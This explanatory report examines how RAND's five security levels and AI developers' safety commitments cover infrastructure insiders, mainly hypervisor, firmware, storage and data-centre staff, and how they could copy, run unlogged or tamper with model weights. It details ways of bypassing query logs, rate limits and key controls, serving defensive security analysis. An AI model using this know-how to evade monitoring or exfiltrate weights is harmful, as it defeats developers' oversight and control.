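# How RAND's Security Levels and AI Developers' Security Commitments Cover Infrastructure Insiders

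## What lies beneath an AI developer's software access controls, and who works there?

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other computers, outside its developer's control. AI developers therefore restrict which employees may use the weights and record what those employees do. Most of these restrictions are software running on machines that other people maintain. These people include server and storage administrators, engineers who maintain low-level code, and technicians who replace broken parts. An infrastructure insider is a person with legitimate access to the layers beneath these software controls, regardless of who employs them.

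Two kinds of document set the public standards for protecting model weights. In 2024 the American research organisation RAND published a scale of five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Developers publish frontier safety policies, which state the safeguards they will apply once their models reach given capabilities. How far either kind covers infrastructure insiders depends on what those insiders can do.

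### The weights and the controls around them

RAND (2024) concentrated on weights partly because training a model costs far more than running it. Training GPT-4 cost a reported $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a model of that generation cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. They can also remove the model's safety training, as Lisa Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force on the highest of RAND's levels, explained in *Security*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares stolen weights to openly released ones, "but potentially without any of the mitigations". It also reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, so the concern about infrastructure insiders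 is based on their access rather than on a record of thefts.

Application-level controls are the permissions, approvals and query logs that software applies on top of the infrastructure. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes the central piece as an "AI gateway", a program that requests to a model pass through. The gateway sends each request to a suitable server, counts the tokens, limits how fast a user can send requests, and filters content. Guo and Tomlinson advise operators to keep a query log of every query and the model's response, partly to catch people who query a model on a large scale to train an imitation of it.

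This arrangement can work well for a researcher or a product manager. Most uses of a model do not require unrestricted read access to the weights, as RAND pointed out, so a developer can give staff a narrow interface to the model without giving them the file. But a permission is only a rule in a program, which is stored on a disk and runs in a server's memory under an operating system, and somebody administers each of those.

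### Down the stack

The host operating system runs directly on the physical server. Its administrators can normally read the files on that server, inspect the programs running there, install new ones and change settings, including those of the logging software. When a customer rents a virtual machine in the cloud, a second operating system, the "guest", runs inside it. ISACA's *The Customer's Responsibility in the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* assigns responsibility for the host to the cloud provider and, in general, responsibility for the guest to the customer. An AI developer that rents servers may therefore have two sets of administrators running the systems that hold its model, one employed by the developer and one by the provider.

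The hypervisor is the software between host and guest that divides one physical server into several virtual machines. It keeps the virtual machines apart, controls which devices each may use, starts and stops them, takes snapshots of them, and moves them between servers while they run (Chandramouli, 2018, *Security Recommendations for Server-based Hypervisor Platforms*). To move a running machine, the hypervisor sends the machine's memory across the network, page by page, until the copy on the new server matches. Operators use these functions to balance load and patch servers without switching customers off, which means that hypervisor administrators routinely handle the contents of other people's machines.

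How much they can read varies by product. Typical commercial hypervisors give administrators full access to the system, according to Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*. Liguori, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, made the remark to set off AWS's own design, called Nitro. On a Nitro server no AWS employee can log in to the host. Maintenance staff have only a short list of commands, all of them logged, and none of the commands can reach customer data. The consultancy NCC Group reviewed the architecture for AWS and found no gaps "as a matter of design". AWS engaged the reviewer, and a review of a design is not an inspection of every running server. Even so, Nitro is a good reason not to assume that any cloud administrator can read any customer's memory. (Confidential computing, which encrypts memory against the host's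 administrators, is another route to the same end.)

AWS's promise about Nitro covers its own staff, though, not the customer's. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* advises customers with very sensitive data to consider shutting out their own administrators as well, which requires the customer to build a specially restricted machine image. An AI developer on Nitro that skips this step leaves its own administrators' access in place.

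Firmware, the code stored in a device, is lower still and runs before or beneath the operating system. Processors' boot systems, network cards, storage controllers and the accelerator chips that run AI models all have it. Guo and Tomlinson rank threats to firmware among the most significant that an AI data centre faces, because malicious code at this level can bypass many ordinary security tools and survive reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk.

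Most servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart, reconfigure or repair the server remotely. It works independently of the server's operating system and stays active when the server is shut down, as NSA (2023) warned in announcing joint guidance with the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Someone who abuses it can disable the protections that check software at start-up and manipulate data on attached storage. The guidance, as quoted in iTnews' *CISA, NSA urge companies to harden up their BMC firmware*, describes the controller's firmware as having "access to all resources" of its server. Operations teams that look after large numbers of servers are the controller's ordinary users. The hardware vendor usually writes the firmware and the server's owner installs it, but NIST's *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure* (2026) also mentions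 updates that a vendor's employee copies onto the equipment.

Storage administrators copy data as part of their job. They create the volumes that hold data and assign them to servers. They also replicate volumes to other sites, take snapshots and run backups, and an image backup contains everything on a device. Copying a volume that holds model weights may therefore look like routine work. NIST notes that an insider can carry out a breach covertly and conceal or remove the traces.

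Encryption can reduce this risk, depending on who controls the keys. If the developer encrypts the weights before they reach the storage system and keeps the keys elsewhere, a copied volume is useless to whoever copied it. If the storage system does the encrypting and unlocks the data for any server that its administrators connect, the encryption protects against little more than disk theft. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* leaves this choice partly to the customer. For services such as its S3 file store, AWS runs the infrastructure, operating system and platform, while customers manage the encryption options and permissions.

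The lowest layer is the building and the hardware. Technicians install servers, connect cables and swap failed parts, while guards and facilities staff control the doors, power and cooling. Guo and Tomlinson say hardware at large AI sites fails daily and sometimes hourly, so people with tools are around these machines all the time. Such workers normally have no account on the system and see no data on a screen, but they can remove a drive, attach a device or replace a component. This may take little equipment, since RAND reports that a $180 USB cable can provide full remote control of a computer.

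### Whose employees they are

Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* always assigns the cloud provider responsibility for the physical data centre, network and servers. Responsibility for the operating system depends on which service the customer buys. The table compares the usual arrangement in a rented cloud with the other common case, in which a developer puts its own servers in a building that another firm runs. The entries are typical, but contracts vary.

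| Layer | Who does the work | Employer in a rented cloud | Employer with own servers in another firm's building |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI software and guest operating system | Platform engineers | Developer | Developer |
| Host operating system and hypervisor | Systems engineers | Cloud provider | Developer |
| Firmware and management controller | Server operations teams, firmware engineers | Cloud provider; hardware vendor for the code | Developer; hardware vendor for the code |
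| Storage and backups | Storage administrators | Cloud provider; developer for permissions and some keys | Developer or a contractor |
| Hardware and building | Technicians, guards, facilities staff | Cloud provider or a data centre operator | Data centre operator; hardware vendor for some repairs |

The employer matters because a developer can vet, train, monitor and dismiss its own staff, but can reach another company's staff only through a contract, an audit or a technical barrier. A promise about "our employees" may cover everyone in the second row of the table or no one, depending on whose facility houses the servers. The second company sometimes does more than house them. In an October 2023 post quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models "outside of OpenAI and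 our technology partner Microsoft", so both companies had staff near those weights.

Guo and Tomlinson describe the resulting problem as a three-way "trust dilemma". Users want their data kept private, the model's owner wants its weights protected from tampering, and the data centre operator has to guard against malicious code from both. A company that develops models and runs its own cloud is two of these three parties, but its hypervisor engineers may still work in a different division from the people who wrote the model's access rules.

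### One query to an internal model

Suppose an employee asks an unreleased model to check some code. If the developer runs a gateway of the kind that Guo and Tomlinson describe and logs its traffic fully, the application will keep roughly these records:

- the employee's account and the time of the request
- the permission or approval that let the request through
- the model and version that answered
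- the text of the query and of the response
- the number of tokens, and any warning that an automatic filter raised

The gateway writes all of these in response to a request. The weights had already been loaded from storage onto the server before the employee typed anything.

A storage administrator manages the volume from which the server loaded the weights. Replicating that volume to another site sends no request to the gateway, so the query log doesn't record it. A hypervisor administrator can take a snapshot of the virtual machine, which captures whatever its disks and main memory contain at that moment, also without going through the gateway. Weights held only in an accelerator's own memory may fall outside the snapshot, but they had to come from a disk, often through main memory. A technician can remove a drive without using any software.

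The storage system may log the replication, the hypervisor's console the snapshot, and the building's badge system the technician's visit. These logs are separate from the query log, and in a rented cloud they may belong to another company. An investigator who checks only the query log will see none of the three actions. Whether any of the three people ends up with *usable* weights depends on encryption, the keys, and designs like Nitro.

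### Three harms

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that developers report on insiders who might "catastrophically misuse, exfiltrate, or maliciously modify" internal models. For infrastructure staff, these acts would be running the model without a record, copying the weights, and altering the model or its logs. They are best considered separately because a safeguard against one may not prevent another.

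Most security measures for weights guard against copying. A leading model's files take up terabytes, and RAND expected their size to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. Limiting how much data may leave a building also helps because the files are so large.

Such a cap does not stop someone who uses the weights without taking them out of the data centre. A person who controls servers there may be able to start a second instance of the model, unconnected to the gateway, and send it queries that are not logged. Only the answers, which are small, would need to leave.

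An insider can also alter the model without exporting it. NIST describes insiders who change stored data to affect its later use, and an insider who did this to weights could make the model behave differently from the one the developer tested. Thiergart worried in particular about covert sabotage, which might show up only as gradual underperformance. Logs are also stored data, and an administrator who can edit them can hide either of the other harms. A query log therefore gives less assurance if the people being monitored can also write to it.

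RAND's report covers the theft, copying and mimicry of model weights, so a developer that measures its security by RAND's levels is measuring its protection against those harms. The report excludes the integrity of models and the misuse of legitimate interfaces from its scope, though many of its measures would help with both.

### Four grades of coverage

Security documents treat these layers unevenly, and a single document may be precise about one and ignore the next. Four grades describe how a document treats a given layer:

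- **Named**: the text states the layer or its staff outright. Guo and Tomlinson give management controllers a subsection of their own.
- **Implied**: only general wording reaches the layer. A promise to protect weights from "insider threats" presumably includes a hypervisor administrator, but does not mention one.
- **Excluded**: the text puts the layer out of scope. Guo and Tomlinson leave the building and its personnel to a separate effort, and Chandramouli leaves out physical access.
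- **Silent**: the text does not mention the layer, even in general terms. A policy that promised only query logging would be silent on firmware.

Deciding whether coverage is implied or the text is silent takes some judgement. "Insider" in a sentence about employees may not include a cloud provider's technician, but a reader who wants reassurance will tend to assume it does.

An AI developer may have strict rules for its storage administrators without publishing them. RAND accepts that AI companies hold security information that they "cannot effectively or responsibly communicate externally". *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* calls for most of its evidence on insiders to be submitted to regulators confidentially, because a malicious employee could exploit the details. When a developer publishes nothing, outsiders have no promise to hold it to and cannot tell whether it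 has any rules.

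## What do RAND's security levels require for infrastructure staff?

RAND counts insiders as a threat starting at SL3, the third of its five security levels. Its example of a well-placed insider is a senior member of a research team, and many SL3 safeguards are software rules about how such people may access the weights. Someone who administers the underlying machines can often bypass these rules. Safeguards that would still work against an administrator, such as a network cable too slow to carry the weights out, first appear at SL4.

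### Where the levels come from

*Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND published in May 2024, is based on interviews with 32 experts (31 according to its conclusion). Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, which develop the most advanced models, and eight of the fourteen worked in security. Most of the others came from government, the security industry and independent AI work. Two specialised in insider threats.

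The researchers used the interviews and published literature to list 38 "attack vectors", or ways of getting closer to a model's weights. These fall into nine categories and range from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. Most had already succeeded in the real world. The researchers also included some newer attacks on AI systems that most of the experts who commented thought likely, and a few state techniques that several experts vouched for without public evidence.

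RAND sorts attackers into five categories of operational capacity (OC). OC1 is roughly one person with some professional skill, a few days and up to $1,000. OC2 is a capable professional with several weeks and $10,000. OC3 is ten experienced people with several months and $1 million. OC4 is a hundred people with a year, $10 million and the help of a state. OC5 is a thousand people with years to work and up to $1 billion.

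Insiders do not fit neatly on a scale based on attackers' budgets. RAND put them in OC3 with crime syndicates because stopping either takes a comparable investment, but acknowledged that the necessary measures only partly overlap. An OC3 insider has much less money and skill than a syndicate but starts with access to sensitive resources. OC1 and OC2 attackers start with no access to the organisation.

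Each security level has a definition and a benchmark. The definition names the attackers that a system at that level should stop. An SL3 system, for example, "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats". The benchmark lists the measures that the researchers estimated as the minimum for stopping those attackers. Developers can build from the benchmark, but a system that meets it might not meet the definition. A hypervisor administrator with a grudge is an insider threat under the SL3 definition, but the measures in the SL3 benchmark might not stop that person.

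### The odds of turning someone

The experts also estimated how likely each grade of attacker was to succeed with each attack. They used a scale from 1 (up to 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent), with each score covering a range of 20 percentage points. The table gives the RAND scores most relevant to infrastructure staff.

| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
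| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a candidate in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Services and equipment the organisation uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Outside vendors who can reach sensitive data | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Penetrating physical hardware security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The bribery score rises from 1 at OC2 to 4 at OC3, which means a single operation by a well-funded criminal group has an estimated 60 to 80 percent chance of getting useful help from an insider. Help counts as useful if it moves the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. The experts also assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only SL1 protections, except in the hardware row, where they assumed it had the hardware protection in question. Each score represents the most capable actor in its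 grade, and repeated attempts would raise the odds.

The scores are rough averages of expert opinion. The experts disagreed most about physical, supply chain and human attacks, the only kinds in this table, and much less about ordinary hacking. But they generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

According to RAND, bribery works more often than people expect, partly because a recruiter can hide who is paying and pretend to represent a cause the employee already believes in. For example, a recruiter might tell an employee who thinks AI is moving too fast that a copied file will help slow it down.

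The report comes closest to describing a powerful infrastructure insider in a passage on "break glass" access, emergency access that skips the normal approvals. Experts told the researchers that even in systems with several layers of defence, a few people may have this access, perhaps including access to every relevant encryption key. The examples include DevOps staff, who deploy software and keep it running. RAND was "particularly concerned" about this route because it bypasses so many other defences.

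### SL1 and SL2 leave insiders out

SL1 requires little more than sensible use of commercial products. The developer makes a best effort to encrypt its weights, stores them mainly with a standard cloud provider, and logs which accounts access the storage.

More of SL2 concerns infrastructure, but RAND notes that the level's threat model still leaves out insiders, "one of the biggest risks for a system at this level". Some of SL2's measures hinder insiders anyway. The developer keeps weights only on servers, encrypts them with 256-bit keys and holds those keys in a separate management system. It records every sensitive interaction in a log that accepts new entries but no edits. It also searches its network for stray copies of the weights or prevents staff from making them.

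SL2's definition of a sensitive interaction includes access to "any code or configuration files that affect the security of the system". Read literally, this includes hypervisor settings. A developer that runs its own hypervisors would then have to log changes to them, while a developer that rents them would depend on its cloud provider's records.

Production servers must install security updates within 21 days, including updates to firmware and microcode, the lowest-level instructions in a processor. This protects against flaws that the vendor has found and fixed, but not against a malicious engineer at the vendor, whose code would arrive in the same updates.

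RAND's security levels require training for employees who "manage storage configuration" and for site reliability engineers, who keep large services running. The training must cover which configuration errors could expose the weights. This rule addresses mistakes by these employees, not theft.

SL2 requires guards to protect the data centre and admit only authorised people. A developer that stores its weights with a standard cloud provider automatically satisfies this requirement. The security team must also review new suppliers, but SL2 has no specific requirement for the authorised technicians who enter the provider's halls every day.

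### SL3 brings them in

SL3 requires the developer to put its weights on machines it shares with no other organisation, and on a cloud network reserved for sensitive data. RAND gives AWS GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud for government work, as an example of such a network and standard AWS as a counterexample. Dedicated machines remove the risk that another customer on the same server could reach the weights, but the provider's administrators remain a risk because they maintain dedicated machines too.

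Most of the SL3 benchmark for insiders concerns authorised users. They may no longer read the weights directly and must work through one of three kinds of interface:

- functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, such as one that accepts text and returns only the model's output
- a secure environment where researchers can run any code they like, but which releases only a trickle of data
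- a computer or room cut off from outside networks, where researchers can work freely but may not carry storage devices in or out

RAND also caps the number of people with each type of access. At most 100 may run arbitrary code with limited output, 50 may use an isolated network with direct access to the weights, and 20 may copy them. Every deliberate copy of the full weights needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

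It is unclear how to count infrastructure staff against these caps, because hypervisor and storage administrators can copy a server's memory or disks without passing through any of these interfaces. If the cap of 20 includes everyone who *could* copy the weights in usable form, a large cloud operation's hypervisor team alone might exceed it, but if it includes only people with formal permission to copy, these administrators don't count. The phrase "the ability to make copies" favours the wider reading, but the section is about controlling access to permitted interfaces, which favours the narrower one. Some of the experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of authorised people fell to perhaps the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or infeasible.

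A rule on multiparty authorisation comes closer to covering infrastructure staff. At least two people must approve any update to sensitive code, and it must not be possible to get round this by, among other things, "accessing files directly rather than through standard tooling". That phrase describes fairly well what a host administrator can do, but the benchmark does not explain how a developer should stop someone who controls the machine from doing it.

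Other measures work through detection and deterrence. The developer runs background checks on all employees and, every six months, extensively screens those with access to weights or other sensitive systems. It watches for unusual traffic volumes. It regularly compares its security software with a protected reference copy, or "gold image", to catch unauthorised changes. An outside team gets employee credentials and tries to break in as an insider would. The team can ask for any further access that would help it test another part of the system. A developer could therefore have the team act as a hypervisor administrator, but the benchmark doesn't require this.

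SL3 also requires two independent security layers, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. This is perhaps the strongest argument that SL3 covers infrastructure staff. A developer that took the requirement seriously would need some protection outside a host administrator's control, in case that administrator defeated everything running on the host. But a developer might also count two pieces of software on the same server as two layers, and the benchmark leaves that judgement to the developer's security team.

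### 285 years or 13 minutes

The second kind of interface lets researchers run any code but tightly limits how much data can leave. It shows most clearly whom SL3's controls restrict. In RAND's example, a server that stores the weights receives code through one connection and returns results through another, which is limited to 400 kilobytes an hour.

At that rate, 3.5 gigabytes leave the server in a year (400 KB per hour × 24 hours × 365 days). Moving one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) of model weights off the server would take about 285 years.

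RAND recommends assuming that a model's effective size is at least ten times smaller than its actual size. A thief might need only part of the model, or might copy a version compressed to four bits per weight, which often performs decently. At a tenth of its actual size, the model would be 100 gigabytes and would still take more than 28 years to copy out.

The researchers' personal allowances are looser. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could receive a gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 such accounts. One dishonest researcher would need over eight years to remove 100 gigabytes, but 50 accounts at full quota could do it in two months. Those accounts would release 600 gigabytes a year, yet RAND also suggests in that passage a yearly total of 1 percent of the weights, which is 10 gigabytes for this model. A developer that adopts the allowances therefore needs an overall limit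 as well.

This arithmetic holds only if data leaves through the limited connection. A software limit is a program on the server that counts outgoing data and stops it at the cap. A host administrator can raise the cap, stop the program, or take a snapshot, which doesn't pass through the program. Over an ordinary 10-gigabit data centre link, a terabyte takes a little over 13 minutes to transfer.

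SL4 requires hardware to limit how fast data can leave, and RAND's example is a cable with limited bandwidth. The limit covers every connection out of the protected area, whereas SL3's covers only some of the interfaces to the weights. An administrator can't raise the cable's speed limit with software commands. Someone would have to enter the building and replace the cable, so protecting the limit depends on physical security.

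The suggested SL4 limit would let data equal to about 5 percent of the weights leave each year. For the one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes, compared with 3.5 gigabytes in the SL3 example. At this rate, copying out the full file would take 20 years, but copying out the reduced 100-gigabyte version would take only two. RAND says more research is needed to set the threshold accurately.

A tighter limit would make it hard for a data centre to serve the public. Fifty gigabytes a year is only about 1.6 kilobytes a second, or roughly 250 words of plain text. The experts argued heatedly about rate limits. Some called them incredibly useful and said they did little harm to legitimate use, while others called them ineffective and very damaging to it.

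### SL4 and SL5 stop trusting software

RAND reasons that at SL4, a developer can no longer trust software assurances or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. This precaution is aimed at state hackers with large stocks of unknown software flaws, but it also helps against administrators because both can take control of the operating system.

Confidential computing, the clearest example, runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area whose contents the host's administrators should be unable to read. RAND requires that the hardware resist physical attack, that the key that encrypts the weights never leave the protected area, and that only audited, signed code run there. RAND asks for the technology only "when available", and noted in 2024 that the versions on AI chips did not yet include protection against physical attack.

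Logs get similar treatment. They pass through a one-way link to a separate network, so administrators on the sending side can't edit them afterward. The link doesn't help when an action never produces a log entry.

SL4's physical rules are much stricter than SL3's, which require two locked doors or checkpoints, frequent patrols for intruders and roughly monthly searches for unauthorised devices. Under SL4, no one person or pair can reach the protected area without further approval or validation, and every entry goes into both a paper and a digital record. Phones, laptops and USB sticks stay outside, and staff remove unneeded communication ports or seal them with epoxy. People with direct access to the weights go through a programme modelled on the one the US military uses for staff who handle nuclear weapons.

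These rules are hard to apply to rented infrastructure. SL4 forbids third parties any access to the weights or the protected area, which in some arrangements is an entire data centre. If a cloud provider owns that data centre, the rule, read literally, would bar the provider's own technicians. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet its storage rules, but thought "a more boutique service" might. Any such arrangement would need at least a separate room for the developer's hardware.

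At SL5, even authorised staff never interact with the system alone. Armed guards protect the site. Inspectors check every device in the isolated network, typically weekly, for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables. SL5 allows no spare keys or recovery system. This removes the "break glass" access that worried the experts, but it also means that losing a key means losing the data.

At SL5, the weights stay either in a completely isolated network or in tamperproof devices. The devices would resemble hardware security modules, the sealed boxes that organisations use to hold their most valuable encryption keys. They could run the model and fine-tune it (adjust it with further training), but would have no function for exporting the weights. RAND considered this design far more robust than anything else it described, and knew of no existing implementation. In 2024 it judged that SL5 as a whole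 was not yet possible.

The isolated network relies more on people. Up to 50 gigabytes a month may leave it, or 600 gigabytes a year, which is more than half of a one-terabyte model. The main safeguard is therefore that several people must review each transfer.

### What the text names

A search of the full text gives a rough idea of what RAND focused on. "Hypervisor" does not appear. "Firmware" appears in the update rules for SL2 and SL3 and in a few passages about attacks, such as one on flaws that exposed millions of servers through the hardware maker Gigabyte. "Administrator" appears once, in a passage about weak alternative login methods, where an administrator opens another user's account.

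General wording can still cover people the text never names. The table below uses the four grades set out earlier to rate what each level adds. Each level includes all the levels before it, so a stronger grade still applies when a later level has a weaker one. The second column covers insiders as a threat, and the others cover the layers insiders work on.

| Level | Insiders as a threat | Host system and hypervisor | Firmware | Storage | Hardware and building |
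|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Excluded | Implied: minimum privileges for each user | Implied: modern hardware with a secure basis for start-up | Named: access controls and logs | Named: cloud provider's guards |
| SL2 | Excluded | Implied: logs of security-related settings | Named: updates within 21 days | Named: encryption, staff training | Named: guards, met by any standard cloud |
| SL3 | Named | Implied: dedicated machines, two-person approval | Named: critical updates within 7 days | Named: few locations, approval for copies | Named: two barriers, regular searches |
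| SL4 | Named | Implied: confidential computing, hardware limits | Implied: source-code audit of all hardware | Named: physically separate storage | Named: no access for one or two people alone |
| SL5 | Named | Implied: devices that cannot export weights | Implied: verified components, vetted suppliers | Named: isolated network or sealed devices | Named: constant supervision, inspections |

In the host column, coverage is never more than "implied", although the measures become much stronger at higher levels. SL4 doesn't mention hypervisor administrators, but it would protect against them better than many rules that did. But because the coverage is only implied, a developer can meet the wording of SL3 without considering these administrators.

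RAND's explicit firmware rules at SL2 and SL3 concern installing updates promptly. The firmware audit at SL4 is the first measure that might catch a malicious vendor engineer, but RAND called GPUs (the chips that run most AI models) and network cards "a particularly large gap" in such audits.

### The cloud provider's people are suppliers

An insider in RAND's definition of OC3 is someone "within the organization", but RAND mostly discusses employees of a cloud provider or hardware vendor under supply chain attacks. One such attack is through vendors with access to information, and RAND's examples include outside experts who help to configure servers. RAND discusses cleaners and maintenance workers under unauthorised physical access, often as a disguise for attackers. In one case, attackers posing as overnight janitors installed devices that record keystrokes at a Japanese bank's London office.

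This affects both the scores and the safeguards. At OC3, the score is 4 for bribery and 2 for vendors with access. A syndicate paying a cloud provider's technician partly fits both categories, so it is hard to tell which score applies.

SL3 guards against insiders at suppliers mainly by requiring any supplier whose employees, code or services could reach sensitive material to prove that its security is commensurate with the developer's own. RAND applies this broadly, extending supply chain monitoring even to air conditioners. (The hackers who took customer data from the US retailer Target in 2013 got in through a heating and ventilation contractor.) For a cloud provider, commensurate security should mean background checks, regular screening and an insider threat programme. But the developer needs a way to verify these measures, and large providers may not let a customer see their personnel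 files.

Under SL3, no third-party service may have access to the weights, but the developer may also store them with a cloud provider. These rules are consistent only if the provider's access doesn't count as third-party access, or if something prevents the provider from reading the weights. Encryption could prevent this while the weights are stored on disk, but they have to be readable in the machine's memory while the model is running. Confidential computing, which protects data in memory, isn't required until SL4.

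### What a claim to meet SL3 would mean

RAND describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and intends them to inform a security team's decisions, not override them. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues set similar levels for research ideas. The paper builds on the levels for weights without replacing them.

A developer that claims SL3 could therefore mean that it has implemented every listed measure, or that it believes its own mix of measures would stop an OC3 attacker. An outsider cannot tell from the label which it means. Either approach could be reasonable, and the second might even protect better against infrastructure insiders if the developer had thought about them and added something like SL4's hardware limits.

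The experts also disagreed about what the higher levels require. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough against any attacker, while others believed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They agreed far more about confidential computing, which many raised independently as the next step.

Such a claim is also limited in scope. The levels concern theft, so a developer could meet all of them and still have promised little about unlogged use or tampering. Two SL3 measures go slightly further. For sufficiently capable models, SL3 rules out any separate interface that avoids the monitoring. But this rule covers which interfaces developers build, and it is unlikely to stop an administrator from starting a private copy of the model. RAND also suggests, but does not require, that developers extend the gold-image checks to the integrity of the whole system.

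### Three insiders against four levels

Suppose a developer runs its model on rented servers. The hypervisor administrator works for the cloud provider, the firmware engineer writes AI chip firmware for a hardware vendor, and the technician repairs machines for the data centre operator. Each acts alone. For SL4 and SL5, also suppose that the developer has found a provider willing to follow the benchmark. At SL5, the developer also keeps the weights in tamperproof devices.

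RAND did not run this test, so the entries are judgements based on the measures it lists. "Open" means little in the benchmark would stop or reveal the act. "Harder" means the person would risk detection or have to get past people and procedures. "Blocked" means a technical or physical barrier should stop the act whatever the person's privileges, if it works as described.

| Insider | Harm | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
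|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor administrator | Copying the weights | Open | Harder | Blocked | Blocked |
| | Unlogged use | Open | Harder | Harder | Harder |
| | Altering the model | Open | Harder | Harder | Harder |
| Firmware engineer | Copying the weights | Open | Harder | Harder | Blocked |
| | Unlogged use | Open | Harder | Harder | Harder |
| | Altering the model | Open | Harder | Harder | Harder |
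| Data centre technician | Copying the weights | Harder | Harder | Blocked | Blocked |
| | Unlogged use | Open | Harder | Harder | Harder |
| | Altering the model | Open | Harder | Harder | Blocked |

**The hypervisor administrator** can defeat SL2 with a snapshot of the running machine, because disk encryption does not protect weights already loaded into memory. SL3 adds screening by the administrator's employer and a better chance that someone will notice a terabyte of traffic. At SL4, a snapshot should contain only encrypted data, and the hardware limit on outgoing bandwidth would slow the removal of anything else. If the developer judges confidential computing unavailable and goes without it, only the bandwidth limit remains.

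Even at the higher levels, using the model is easier than stealing it. RAND specifies what code may run inside SL4's protected area, which exists to answer queries, and what may come out, but it doesn't require every query to pass through a logged gateway first. An administrator inside might be able to send queries directly, and the answers would be small enough to fit within any rate limit. SL4's close monitoring of communications could catch this. RAND accepts that even SL5's sealed devices don't protect against abuse of legitimate interfaces, and points instead to its limits on outside connections and its measures for making the model harder to exploit. SL5 also forbids working alone, which is probably the bigger obstacle for an administrator.

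At SL2, the administrator could alter the model by replacing the stored weights, and might go unnoticed. The gold image at SL3 covers software relevant to the weights' security, but not necessarily the weights themselves. At SL4, the administrator no longer has the key and would struggle to make a targeted change, but could still delete or damage the file. The devices at SL5 permit fine-tuning, so someone who gained access to that function could misuse it to change the model's behaviour without breaking any seal.

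**The firmware engineer** doesn't need to enter the building or log in, because the developer promptly installs the engineer's code itself. The gold image helps only if the malicious code arrives after the developer has made the reference copy, since code in an official update becomes part of the reference. The SL4 audit might find it, but this engineer works on the chips where RAND saw the largest gap. Confidential computing may not help, because it relies on the chip to enforce the protection. The hardware limit on output still applies, so malicious code could send out only a small fraction of the weights each year.

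SL5 requires the device to enforce its restrictions in hardware, not only by checking that its code carries a valid signature, so that approved but malicious firmware should still be unable to export the weights. RAND gives less detail on firmware that quietly degrades or changes what the model does, which is perhaps the harm a chip vendor's engineer is best placed to cause.

**The data centre technician** is the one insider SL2 already hinders, because a stolen drive contains only encrypted weights. RAND warns that encryption alone does not stop someone with physical access, who can attach a device and wait for a legitimate user to unlock the data. SL3 requires only monthly searches, so such a device would have plenty of time to work. SL4's rules forbid the technician from bringing one in, and hardware that met RAND's conditions would resist the attack even if the technician broke those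 rules.

Repairs weaken these protections. SL4 lets a technician in without an escort once somebody approves the visit, and at a large site where parts fail daily, approvals are likely to become routine. SL5 requires an escort, inspections of replaced parts, and a sealed case around the weights. The escort would also have to know the hardware well enough to recognise tampering disguised as a repair.

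## Can hardware-protected computing keep infrastructure staff away from model weights?

Confidential computing runs a model inside a hardware-protected trusted execution environment (TEE), which can stop most infrastructure staff from reading the model's weights during use. Some insiders can still get past this protection, including whoever controls the decryption keys and, as researchers showed in 2025, people who can attach equipment to the server.

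### From power-on to a decrypted model

No one can yet run a large model on encrypted weights at a useful speed, so the weights have to be readable somewhere. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by a security company and the developer of the Claude models, describes how to confine them to a TEE. It assumes an attacker who controls every machine, network and storage system outside the TEE, possibly as an insider. The process has five steps:

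1. As the server starts, a security chip computes a hash of each piece of code, from the boot code to the program that will load the model. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any of the code changes.
2. The program in the TEE creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware puts the public key and the hashes into an attestation document and signs it.
3. The program sends this document to a key server, which checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the approved code.
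4. If they match, the key server encrypts the weights' decryption key so that only this program can open it, and sends it back.
5. The program decrypts the weights inside the TEE. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with a key that the hypervisor and host operating system never have.

The host's administrators pass these messages along and may store the encrypted weights, but they never hold the key. If one of them swaps in a program that copies the weights out, the hash changes and the key server doesn't release the key.

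With a TEE, the developer has to trust the chip's maker, the people who approve the program, and whoever runs the key server, instead of everyone who administers the host, the hypervisor and the storage, as on an ordinary server. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, aims to make breaking into a TEE "not an economically or logically viable attack", but doesn't claim to make it impossible.

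### Who keeps the key?

A cloud provider's key service is the most convenient place to store the key, but anyone who can edit the service's access policy can decrypt the weights. In an example from the white paper, an attacker takes over a developer's AWS administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage, grants themselves permission to use the key, and decrypts the file without accessing the TEE. The provider's staff could do much the same, because the provider has physical and network access to the key service.

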